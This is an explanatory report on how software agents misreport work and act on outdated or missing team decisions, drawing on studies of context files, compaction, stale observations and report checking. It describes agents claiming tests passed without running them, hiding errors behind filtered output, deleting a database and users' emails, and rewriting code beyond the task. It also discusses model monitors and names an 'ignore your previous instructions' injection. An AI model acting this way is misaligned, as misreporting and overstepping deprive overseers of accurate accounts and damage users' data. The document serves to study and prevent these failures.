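
Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes limit the damage an agent can do but do not make its reports more accurate, so a user who asks whether data is recoverable still has to check the agent's answer.

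### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to link each claim to its evidence. Yang and colleagues propose that a report should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and whatever remains unchecked. The refund agent's message would become "Moved 700 of 1,200 (provider's records, Tuesday 12:00). 500 not started." About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted concerned outcomes, such as "all tests pass", and such claims need a link to the action that verified them. In one session, the agent made that claim after only searching through the test files, so it would have had no test run to link to.

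However, a link can lead to genuine evidence for something other than the claim, as it did with the health check on the previous version. People also have to open the links and judge what they find. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite an experiment in which an interface for finding errors in agents' traces raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. And if a report omits a fact, there is no claim to link, so links would not have told Ben about the five working days.

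Software, rather than the model, can fill in parts of the report from the logs. For the refunds, it could add the number moved (700), the number remaining (500) and the number of errors. Ben would then have seen the 500 whatever the agent wrote. *Low-Cost Assays* uses a similar automated comparison to count runs in which the agent claims that tests passed without having run any, and runs in which it executes a destructive command and never mentions it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that in at least 43 of 300 failures that coding agents had missed, the failing test was already listed in the agents' own test output. A field listing the tests that still fail could have shown the reader those 43.

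The weakness is that somebody has to choose the fields in advance, and a count by country would not have been among them. A log also shows only that an action ran, not that its result was right. It may be incomplete too, because the agent chooses the commands. One agent in Yang's study filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, 236, and then reported "All clean". The filter would have removed any error messages, and a later check found an error.

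A second reader, usually another model, can check the report against the whole trace. Yang and colleagues built one with GPT-6 Astra and gave it their list of typical discrepancies. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. With only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct.

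Other second readers have accepted too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to judge whether logs supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. The same developer made Claude Haiku 4.5 and most of the agents it judged, and models may favour text like their own.

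A second reader that writes its own summary can also omit things. To review Opus 5's behaviour in training, Anthropic used a model to summarise about 1.5 million episodes. Other models read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. Anything the summariser treated as routine would probably not have reached that person. Adding agents does not solve this either. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of a review to other agents, the agents read more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap. A second reader is therefore more useful if it checks the report's claims one by one and lists what the report left out than if it writes another account. Even then, it cannot find the Canadian decision, which is not in the trace.

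People can also make spot checks. If Chloe looks up 20 of the 700 moved refunds at random, she has a 78% chance of finding at least one Canadian refund. She will recognise that refund as a mistake only if she knows about Tuesday's decision. A checker who had only Ana's instruction would approve all 20. Spot checks also often miss rare faults. If three of the 700 refunds had gone to the wrong customer, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 8% of the time.

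Yang and colleagues suggest checking most carefully the claims that decide what people do next. In the refund job, this means looking at the provider's records before Ben writes to customers, which takes a minute. Random spot checks are more useful for testing the second reader. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich discovered how lenient theirs was only because a person judged 99 of the same claims without seeing its verdicts. They then drew no conclusions from its count of unsupported claims. A team that relies on a model to check reports can have a person judge a few dozen claims in the same way, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

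## Context files and project memory

A team can give an agent information for later sessions by writing it down where the agent or its harness will find it. Teams use four main kinds of record, and the kind they choose affects whether a fact enters the context window.

| Record | Typical contents | Who writes it | How it reaches the model | In the refund job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context file | Commands, conventions, layout of the project | Developers, or an agent at their request | The harness loads it at the start of each session | "Compare the two providers' totals after every batch" |
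| Specification | What one part of a system, or one job, has to do | Usually a person working with an agent | A person names it, or the agent finds and opens it | "Move all 1,200 open refunds" |
| Decision log | A decision, its reasons, who made it and when | People after a meeting, or an agent | As for a specification | "Canadian refunds stay with the old provider" |
| Automatic memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent | The harness loads the notes or retrieves some of them | "700 moved by Tuesday noon" |

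Only the context file reliably reaches the model without anyone having to remember it, but it takes up room in every session, even when it is irrelevant. A decision log takes up no room until the agent opens it, but the refund agent had no reason to look for a decision about Canada. A team can combine the two by keeping decisions in the log and putting a short instruction in the context file, such as "read the decision log before each batch".

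### What real files contain

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 context files for the programming agents Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 public code repositories. The median length was between 336 and 535 words, depending on the agent. A Python library for bioinformatics had a 21-line file covering commands, code style and folder layout. Another project's file had 329 lines in 74 sections.

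Context files contain mostly practical information. One project's developers tell agents which tests to run, that the core tests take about two seconds, and that agents must never cancel them. Others list naming rules or the folder where business logic belongs. In a sample of 332 files that the researchers classified by hand, 76% had instructions about testing, 71% about how to write the code and 68% about the system's architecture. Security appeared in 15% and performance in 14.5%.

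Context files rarely describe the current state of the work. The closest category, planning and organising the project, appeared in 5% of the files. A context file is usually a set of standing rules, so Ana probably would not have thought to record a decision about 200 refunds there.

Developers keep updating these files. Between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the agent, changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes), and the edits were typically one to three days apart. Most edits make the file longer. Of 100 later commits that the researchers read, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. In one project, developers ask agents to update the file whenever they learn something future tasks might need, so the file also serves as automatic memory.

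Many projects also have several context files, because different agents look for different file names. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) examined 3,387 files in 1,000 repositories and found that formats often coexist. It also compared 386 pairs of sections by hand and found divergent information in 16% of them. Two colleagues who use different agents on the same project may therefore be giving them different rules without knowing it.

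### When one file is too small

A large project needs more documentation than an agent can comfortably load in every session. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a three-layer approach used for a multiplayer simulation with 108,000 lines of code. Claude Code wrote the simulation over 283 sessions under the direction of Vasilopoulos, who trained mainly in chemistry. The first layer was a "constitution" of about 660 lines, loaded in every session. The second gave 19 specialist agents their own instructions for one area each, such as networking. The third held 34 documents about single parts of the system, which agents could search when needed. The project had about one line of documentation and supporting software for every four lines of code.

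The constitution also had a table linking kinds of change to specialists. If a change affected networking, for example, the main agent had to consult the networking specialist first. This addresses the refund agent's difficulty, because the main agent only has to recognise the kind of job it is doing and does not need to suspect that something is missing.

Vasilopoulos reports several cases in which the documents seemed to help. One explained which game data the software should save permanently and which it should discard. It came up in 74 sessions over four weeks, and no saving bugs appeared during that time. In another case, an agent searched for a document about how items drop in the game and found none. It then read about ten source files and wrote the document before anyone changed the code.

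That empty search was useful because the code showed that something was undocumented. An empty search for "Canada" in the refund team's log would not show that anything was missing from the log.

Keeping the documents correct took one to two hours a week. Vasilopoulos worked alone on a single project and had no comparison without the documents, so the cases show only that written records can carry one person's decisions from session to session. It remains untested whether they work as well among several people, who each make decisions the others have not heard about.

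### Do context files help agents succeed?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, reports the most careful experiment on this question. Agents had to fix real bugs and add features, starting from the code as it stood before the developers made each change. An agent succeeded if its version passed all the tests. The experiment used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written a context file, and 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark based on popular repositories, none of which had a context file.

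Each agent attempted each task without a context file and with one it had generated using the method its developer recommends. On 138 of the tasks, it also attempted the task with a file written by the project's developers. The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

| Compared with no file | Tasks | Change in success rate (points) | p-value | Change in cost |
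|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file | 300 from SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated file | 138 | −2 | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' file | 138 | +2.4 | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. If the developers' files made no difference, a gap of at least 2.4 points would still turn up about one time in five (p = 0.21), so the experiment does not establish a gain or rule out a small one. Developers' files did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038), though this was one of four comparisons and the evidence is not strong.

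The agents used the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. With a context file they ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which explains the higher cost. With the developers' files, GPT-5.2 also used 20% more reasoning tokens.

Eight of the 12 developers' context files had an overview of the project, but the overviews did not help. Agents with a context file took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it when the contents were already in its context window.

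Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs on 17 tasks with Claude Code and Codex. The data ruled out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. Khatri's explanation is that the agents failed because they designed a feature badly or connected the parts wrongly, and seldom because they lacked a fact about the repository that a file could have supplied.

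The design of the ETH experiment also left the files little to contribute. The researchers had a model rewrite every task description to make it detailed and precise, and checked that it was specific enough to solve the task. Ana's instruction to move the refunds, by contrast, left out a fact that only the people at a meeting knew, and no agent could have worked it out from the payment software. Generated files cannot supply such facts either, because an agent that writes a file from the code can only include what another agent could find there. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving generated files out for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that the project's ordinary documentation does not already cover.

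Passing tests is also a narrow measure of success. A change can pass every test and still break the team's conventions, which take up much of a typical file. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues looked at two projects before and after developers added a four-space indentation rule. The share of agents' lines that broke the rule fell from 61% to 11% in one project and from 20% to 8% in the other. Other things may have changed in those projects too, but the drop suggests that a file can change how agents work without changing how often they succeed. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of 164 scholarly works and other records, Jarmak (2026) similarly reports that an improvement in one part of a system often fails to show up in the final outcome.

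All four models are now old. Anthropic has since moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5, and OpenAI from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. Better models may need less guidance about code they can read, but they will still need to be told what people decided in a meeting.

### Why another experiment found savings

Another experiment seems to contradict the ETH result on cost. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten repositories, with and without the context file. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median number of output tokens (the text the model writes) fell by 17%. The researchers did not measure whether the changes were correct, but they looked at 50 of them to check that the agent had made a serious attempt.

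Part of the contradiction arises because the teams counted different things. Output tokens are a small part of the text that an agent processes. In Lulla's runs, the median total was about 224,000 tokens without the file and 227,000 with it, so the total hardly changed even though the runs got shorter. The ETH cost figure covers everything the model read and wrote.

The tasks and context files also differed. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines in no more than five files, and only used context files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. The changes behind the ETH tasks averaged 119 lines, and the largest was nearly 2,000. The two results might both be right if a context file reduces an agent's hesitation on small fixes but leads it to run extra tests on larger ones.

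GPT-5.2 wrote more reasoning text with a context file in one experiment, while a closely related model wrote less text overall in the other. Nobody has yet taken both sets of measurements on the same tasks, so the explanation is a reasonable guess. A team concerned about cost can run a dozen of its own typical jobs with and without the file.

### Is a file common ground?

Suppose Ana had added the line "Canadian refunds stay with the old provider" to the context file on Tuesday evening. The decision would not yet be common ground between her, the agent and Chloe, because writing the line is only what Clark and Brennan call the presentation, and the acceptance would still be missing.

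Ana could be surer that the agent has the sentence than that Ben has read an email, because the harness loads the file. She would still have no evidence of how the agent interprets it until the agent acts. If the file contains an instruction to use uv and the trace then shows the agent using uv, that is a fitting next turn and shows that the agent took up the instruction.

For many instructions, this evidence is hard to get. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied context files from 268 repositories and 6,541 commits that agents made there. Of the 1,145 explicit and concrete instructions in the part of the data that a person checked, only 585 could be verified from the files the agent produced. "Run the linter" (a program that checks code for likely mistakes) is clear, but the finished code looks the same whether or not the agent ran it, so a reviewer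 would have to look in the trace.

Agents followed the instructions in most of the cases that Voria and colleagues could check, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. Small samples exaggerate this split, because about a quarter of the evaluated instructions applied to only one commit, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. Still, the result is less favourable than the one from ETH Zurich, which mainly concerned whether agents used the tools named in a file. If an agent follows one instruction, a team can't conclude that it will follow the rest.

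Informing an absent colleague is harder, because nothing makes Chloe read the file on Wednesday morning. The file's history shows who edited each line but, like the agent's log, not who has read it, so Ana can't count on Chloe knowing about Canada.

A context file can become common knowledge if a team has a firm habit of reading it before starting an agent. Each member can then assume that the others have read it, just as people assume that everyone has seen a notice on an office door they all pass. I think this works for rules that rarely change, such as which tests to run. It works badly for recent decisions, because members would have to reread the file after every meeting.

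Acceptance has to be shown in another way. Before it acts, the agent can state which refunds it will leave, move and bring back. Colleagues can each answer a question about the job, which is better evidence of understanding than nodding at a page. A scientific team working on biological data has made this a routine.

### Three teams and their records

Lindley and colleagues studied this team, along with a machine-learning team and their own working group, to find out why shared records so often fail to maintain common ground between people and agents. The scientific team kept its slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in one repository that people and agents could both use. Before writing any analysis code, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time, a process the team called a question loop. The answers went into a specification that later guided the agent.

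In one loop, three members gave three different answers to the same question, an existing disagreement that had not shown up in any document. The refund team could expect similar disagreement if the agent asked how many refunds were still to be moved. Ben would say none. Ana, who knows about Canada and has seen the count of 700, would subtract it from 1,000 and say 300. The agent's own plan has 500, and the right answer is 350.

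One weakness of question loops was that the software was designed for one person to be in charge of the session, so a joint discussion could easily turn into one person typing while the others commented. The shared repository also did not highlight changes, and people did not necessarily check it for updates.

The machine-learning team relied on meetings instead, with quarterly goals, two-week work periods and weekly discussions. Members described times when everyone believed they shared an objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what would count as success, and often nobody noticed until the next meeting. The team seldom wrote down the reasons for its decisions, and people who missed a meeting usually caught up by talking to a colleague, which also left no record.

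The researchers' own group wrote down far more. Its agents marked the text they added to papers and linked it to ledger entries, so members could tell which passages came from an agent. But this did not keep the group's goal files up to date with its thinking.

### A record and its current status

Lindley and colleagues conclude that a team needs to distinguish a record (a goal, a plan or a description of somebody's role) from its status, meaning how people should treat it now. Status includes whether the record is current or historical, whether later work has upheld or superseded it, and how far people accept it. For a role, it means whether the person or agent is still suited to it. In their example, a file set out the aim of a meeting with some engineers. The file was current while an agent used it to draft a plan, and became historical soon after the meeting, although nobody had edited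 it.

Status can also differ from person to person, since one colleague may regard a result as verified while another does not. The paper therefore warns against treating status as an objective label that software can attach automatically. People establish and change status through what the paper calls interaction mechanisms, such as asking for clarification, checking evidence or recording the outcome of a discussion.

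They describe the resulting pattern as a cycle of building, acting, drifting and rebuilding. In the refund job, Ana's instruction builds a basis for action, and the agent acts on it by moving 700 refunds. The meeting then causes drift because it supersedes the instruction, which itself stays the same. Rebuilding would mean telling the agent about the change and checking what it now intends to do, but nobody does either on Tuesday.

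Rebuilding takes time, and some drift is harmless or even useful, so Lindley and colleagues want teams to concentrate on "consequential moments", when somebody is about to act on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. The start of the agent's next batch is one such moment, but the agent's next status message usually isn't.

They therefore advise designers to build software that helps people judge whether a record still holds and shows who has the expertise and responsibility to check it. The software should preserve harmless disagreements, save the reasons for decisions without saving every conversation, and make clarifying questions a normal part of the work. It should also help teams keep up their conventions, show a record's status to those who need it, and prompt people to rebuild before a consequential action.

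The distinction is useful, but an instruction's status is hard to record. If Ana marks her instruction "current", the mark will be as wrong as the instruction by Tuesday evening. Recording who last confirmed the instruction and when ("Ana, Tuesday 08:55") works better, because that stays true whatever happens next. But the agent could not tell from this entry that a meeting had followed, so it would still have to ask before each large batch.

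Chen and colleagues' acceptance labels helped some of the models they tested, which gives some experimental support for keeping status separate from content. But those labels recorded a single past event, so they provide little evidence about whether software can track a status that keeps changing.

The framework has no such support yet. Lindley and colleagues drew it partly from the three cases, so those cases cannot test it, and the researchers have not applied it to a new team. The cases are small, all involve knowledge work with software agents, and one is the researchers' own group. AI systems also helped to analyse the interviews, which may have affected the themes that emerged. A proper test would have to follow teams for weeks and compare what members and agents take to be current before and after each meeting.

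## Acting on stale or missing team context

When the refund agent resumes on Wednesday, it still has Ana's instruction to move everything, which the team replaced on Tuesday afternoon. An agent can end up acting on wrong information about its team's work in four ways, which need different remedies.

| Problem | In the refund job | Where the right information is |
|---|---|---|
| Stale observation: something the agent read has since changed | Chloe returns 50 refunds by hand, while the agent's context window still lists them as moved | In the provider's records |
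| Outdated instruction: a rule or request no longer applies | After the meeting, the agent still has "move all 1,200 refunds" | With the people who changed it |
| Missing decision: nobody passed it on | The agent never receives the Canadian decision | With the people who were at the meeting, and in their notes |
| Lost instruction: compaction removed it | Ana tells the agent about Canada, and the summary omits it | In the saved trace |

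### When something changes after the agent has read it

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define a stale observation formally. Suppose an agent reads a resource R, such as a file or a database record, and the result o enters its context window. Let C(j) be the contents of the window at a later step j, and let read(R, j) be what the agent would get by reading R again at that step. Then:

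stale(o, j) ⇔ o ∈ C(j) and o ≠ read(R, j)

In one example, an agent maintains software for a shop that offers free shipping above a certain order total. The agent reads the configuration file, where the threshold is 100. Someone else then lowers it to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, which is now wrong.

The definition covers only the first row of the table. Ana's instruction never becomes stale in this sense, because rereading her message would return the same words. The Canadian decision is not covered either, because the agent never read anything about Canada. The definition also misses conclusions drawn from stale observations. If the agent notes that an order of 60 does not ship free and compaction then removes the file contents, the context window no longer contains a stale observation but still contains the mistake.

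Liu and colleagues built Concord, software that deals with stale observations. Whenever a tool result enters the context window, Concord records the source, version and part it came from. When the source changes, Concord finds the results that came from the changed part. After a small edit, it replaces the old text in the window with the new text. After a large one, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the source again.

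The researchers tested it on 40 questions that each required facts from several documents. They changed a fact in a document, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the original, so the agent's copy no longer matched the correct file. All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when nobody altered the files.

| After the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, three models together |
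|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got no signal | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| The agent got a one-line alert | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 1.66 million |
| The agent had to view the change before answering | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 2.65 million |
| Concord repaired the context | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1.42 million |

The alert helped only when the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. A team that posts "the plan has changed" in an agent's chat should therefore include the new plan.

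The failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary work because the researchers changed a file at the worst moment in every task. The prototype also noticed only edits made through one particular tool. For the refund job, Concord would need a signal from the payment provider or would have to check the provider's records regularly. Even then, the records would not show why Chloe had returned the 50 refunds, so the agent might still move them again.

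### Outdated rules in project files

An agent can read the current state of the work correctly and still follow a rule that no longer fits it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose context file and code followed different conventions. In one, the context file contained the line "Use print() for progress messages", while every existing module used logging. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature that required four or five choices between the file's conventions and the code's. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file contained one extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree and to report each inconsistency.

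| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the outdated file. With it, the share that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

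Claude Code's reports show that noticing a conflict between CLAUDE.md and the code isn't enough for an agent to resolve it correctly. One reply listed four conventions in the existing modules "which go against CLAUDE.md", so the agent had compared the two and blamed the code. Codex CLI went further in 20 runs and changed the old code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

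An outdated standard can be worse than none. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents choices in which one option was objectively better, such as storing money as whole cents instead of decimal fractions. The agents chose the better option every time when a written standard required it, and 33% of the time when there was no standard. When an outdated standard required the worse option, they never chose the better one, even though it was already used in the existing code.

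The projects in these two experiments were artificial, but *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) used three outdated lines from real repositories. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were asked to fix bugs in those repositories across 732 runs, with each line left outdated, corrected or removed. The agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and the outdated procedure for adding a component in 55 of 80. They never used the outdated file location, because none of the bugs required that file.

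The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, because a wrong path produces an error and the agent can search for the right one. But the errors were easy to miss. The outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, and the agents had shortened its output in a way that made it appear to succeed. Sonnet's first check of the fix ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command.

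None of the agents corrected the file, and only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path mentioned the problem in the final report. This was reasonable, since the task was to fix a bug, not to maintain documentation, but the next session will read the same outdated line. Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. Agents guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs when the procedure was deleted, and in none when it was corrected.

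Ana's instruction is more like the coding conventions than the wrong path, because the new provider accepts a Canadian refund like any other and the agent gets no error to recover from.

### How often project files are wrong

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an automatic checker on 356 public repositories and found that 23% contained references to code that no longer existed. One author checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and confirmed only 32. The checker also missed references that developers added after first creating a file. Treude and Baltes therefore regard the 23% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

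Individual references are wrong much less often than the 23% might suggest. Their checker flagged between 1.0% and 1.4% of references, depending on the type of file. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) similarly estimates that 2.2% of 41,090 references to files and folders were real errors. Developers corrected 61% of the references that became outdated, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

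Outdated documents can also mislead people through an agent. In a public statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon wrote that one involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool evidently had no information that the page was out of date, and the engineer got a confident answer instead of the page itself, whose age might have made them suspicious.

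Accounts differ on how much AI tools contributed to Amazon's outages. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that an internal document originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but that this reference disappeared before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon says only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

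### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute their result to how the context file and the code reach the model. The harness sends the context file to the model as an instruction, whereas code arrives as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" cannot take control of an agent. An outdated line in a context file therefore also ranks above the code, even if the line only described the code.

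Claude Code also introduces the file with a note that the model must follow it exactly. The note can't be the main cause, because Codex CLI doesn't add one and followed the file even more often.

The effect of the extra sentence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because any model that obeys a specific instruction about conflicts would behave the same way, whatever it had learned about ranking. A more direct test would present the same outdated rule as tool output, for example in a document the agent opens while working, and check whether the agent still follows it instead of the code.

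The wording of an instruction matters as well as its rank. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to use the opposite of the convention found in all of a project's existing code, and made the request in different ways. Every request was in the task description, so they all reached the model as instructions of equal rank. A written rule that stated its priority over the existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 runs. An example of the desired code without that statement succeeded in only 38 of 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored it in all 15 runs of one task.

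Without instructions, agents follow the conventions in existing code. When all the existing code used the opposite of the convention they preferred on their own, they followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. One example in the part of the project they were extending could also outweigh two examples in other files.

### A new rule that the code has not caught up with

Xu and Wu's sentence assumes that the code is more up to date than the file. When a team has just adopted a new rule, the file is more up to date. Ghimire and Damian studied rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that 33 of 184 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. In 26 of those cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One team told agents in its file not to use an interface library because the team was "actively removing" it. The code imported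 the library in 132 places at the time and in 74 by the end of the study.

Xu and Wu studied only outdated files, but their results suggest how the sentence would affect agents when a rule is new. If the teams in their 40 projects had adopted the rules in the files the day before, the agents would have had the same files and code as in the experiment. They would presumably have made the same choices unless they checked the dates in the project's history. Without the sentence, they would have correctly followed the new rule about 90% of the time, but with it they would have wrongly followed the old code about 91% of the time.

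Teams can avoid this by writing into a rule that it takes priority over existing code, as Zhu and colleagues did: "This instruction takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers." They also put a rule of this kind in the context files of four real open-source projects whose code did the opposite. Agents followed it and passed the tests in 117 of 120 runs, compared with none of 120 without it. Those agents were not given Xu and Wu's instruction to prefer the code, and nobody appears to have tested the two conflicting instructions together.

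A team could resolve the conflict in advance with a different instruction: "Follow the existing code when the documentation disagrees with it, unless the documentation states that it replaces what the code does. Report every disagreement." This wording is untested, and a rule that overrides the code does the most harm if the team later changes its mind and leaves the rule in the file. Such a rule should carry a date and a condition for removing it, such as the day the last module changes over. The reporting half of Xu and Wu's sentence is useful whether the code or the documentation is out of date, because it lets a person decide.

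In the refund job, suppose Ana adds a new rule, "Canadian refunds stay with the old provider", to the context file on Tuesday evening. The new provider's records still show 50 Canadian refunds the agent has moved. An agent with a general instruction to follow existing practice could treat those 50 as the practice to follow. A safer rule would add "This replaces the instruction to move all refunds" and tell the agent to move those 50 back.

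### Instructions that compaction removes

An agent may receive the right instruction and then lose it. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied how this can happen, prompted by a report that year of an agent deleting a user's emails. They told an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but "don't act until I tell you to". The software compacted the conversation when it reached 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

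In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards it did so in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had kept the task but dropped the instruction to wait for permission. The summary preserved the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Most of the losses did no harm in this test only because the agent happened not to delete anything.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a request to delete promotional emails and spam.

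The agent in this experiment used gpt-oss-120b, a model from 2025. In a wider test with several summarising models, mostly small ones, summaries kept an average of 17% of the instructions that the researchers inserted into long conversations. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that summaries kept 81% of 269 user requirements in 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. The difference is understandable, since Wang and colleagues counted only instructions about how to behave and joined unrelated conversations to reach the required length.

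But in the real sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, compared with 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can often recover what to build from the files it has already written. An instruction not to touch something, such as "Leave the Canadian refunds alone", usually exists only in the conversation.

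The losses also accumulate, because each summary draws on the one before. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules, including no internet access. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the software had asked the model to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. A team would not have noticed these losses from the benchmark scores, which for most models hardly depended on how often compaction occurred. The losses also did not explain why some agents broke the rules, because those agents had started doing so before the first compaction.

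In Wang's experiments, storing such instructions separately preserved more than 90% of them. A second step extracted them from the conversation and added them to the summary unchanged. A team without such software can put the instruction in a context file, if the harness reloads the file after compaction. Somebody then has to delete the instruction from the file when it no longer applies.

### What would have caught the Canadian decision

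In nearly all these experiments, the right information was available to the agent in a file, in the code or earlier in the conversation. A decision that nobody has passed on is harder to detect, because checking those sources more carefully may reveal nothing. The table compares five checks the refund agent could make before its next batch.

| Check | Would it reveal the decision? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
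| Read the provider's records again | No. They still show 700 moved and 500 not moved | Seconds |
| Load the context file again | Only if somebody has added the decision | Seconds |
| Search the meeting notes for refunds since Tuesday 08:55, the time of Ana's instruction | Yes, if the notes are complete and the agent has access | A few tool calls |
| Ask Ana "Has anything changed?" | Perhaps not. She believes the agent already has the decision, so she may answer "No, go ahead" | About a minute |
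| Tell Ana "Next I will move all 500 remaining refunds" and wait for her answer | Yes. She expects 300 | About two minutes, plus the wait |

Telling Ana the plan is the most reliable check because she can compare it with her own understanding. Her figure of 300 is also wrong, because she doesn't know about the 50 misplaced refunds, but it differs enough from 500 that she would investigate.

If the agent did this before every batch of 100, the whole job would take 12 messages and 24 minutes of Ana's time. If reversing a wrong batch takes five hours, as assumed earlier, the messages would save time on average only if the chance of such a mistake during the job was above 8%. Asking only when the agent resumes after a break of several hours would take less of her time. In this case that means one message on Wednesday morning, which would save time on average if the chance of a mistake it could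 prevent was above 0.7%. This rule would miss a decision made while the agent was working, so a team that meets often should also limit how many refunds the agent can move without asking.

The wait could matter more than the two minutes. If Ana is busy until noon, 500 customers wait three hours longer for their refunds. Meanwhile, the agent could search the notes or prepare the batch without sending it.

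Ana will probably answer "Leave the Canadian ones", which doesn't mention the 50 Canadian customers who have already been moved. The agent should therefore check her decision against its finished work as well as its plan. It can look up the customers' countries, find the 50 and ask Ana whether to return them, which would take her another minute to answer.

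## One agent working with many team members

If the refund agent told Ana its plan on Wednesday morning, she would correct it, but Ben would still believe that all 1,200 refunds had moved. An agent that works for a team must keep several people informed, and those people must be able to rely on one another as well as on the agent. This takes more than common ground between each pair of them.

Suppose that to bring back the 50 misplaced refunds, at nine o'clock Ana must pause the agent, Chloe must reopen an account with the old provider, and Ben must hold his replies to customers. Each step causes trouble unless the others happen too. Ana explains the plan to Ben by phone and to Chloe in the corridor, and Ben and Chloe discuss it over lunch without mentioning Ana. Every pair now has the plan as common ground, but Ben doesn't know whether Ana knows that Chloe has heard it. Ana will wait if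 she thinks Chloe hasn't, so Ben waits. One message to all three would have prevented this, because each would have seen that the others had received it.

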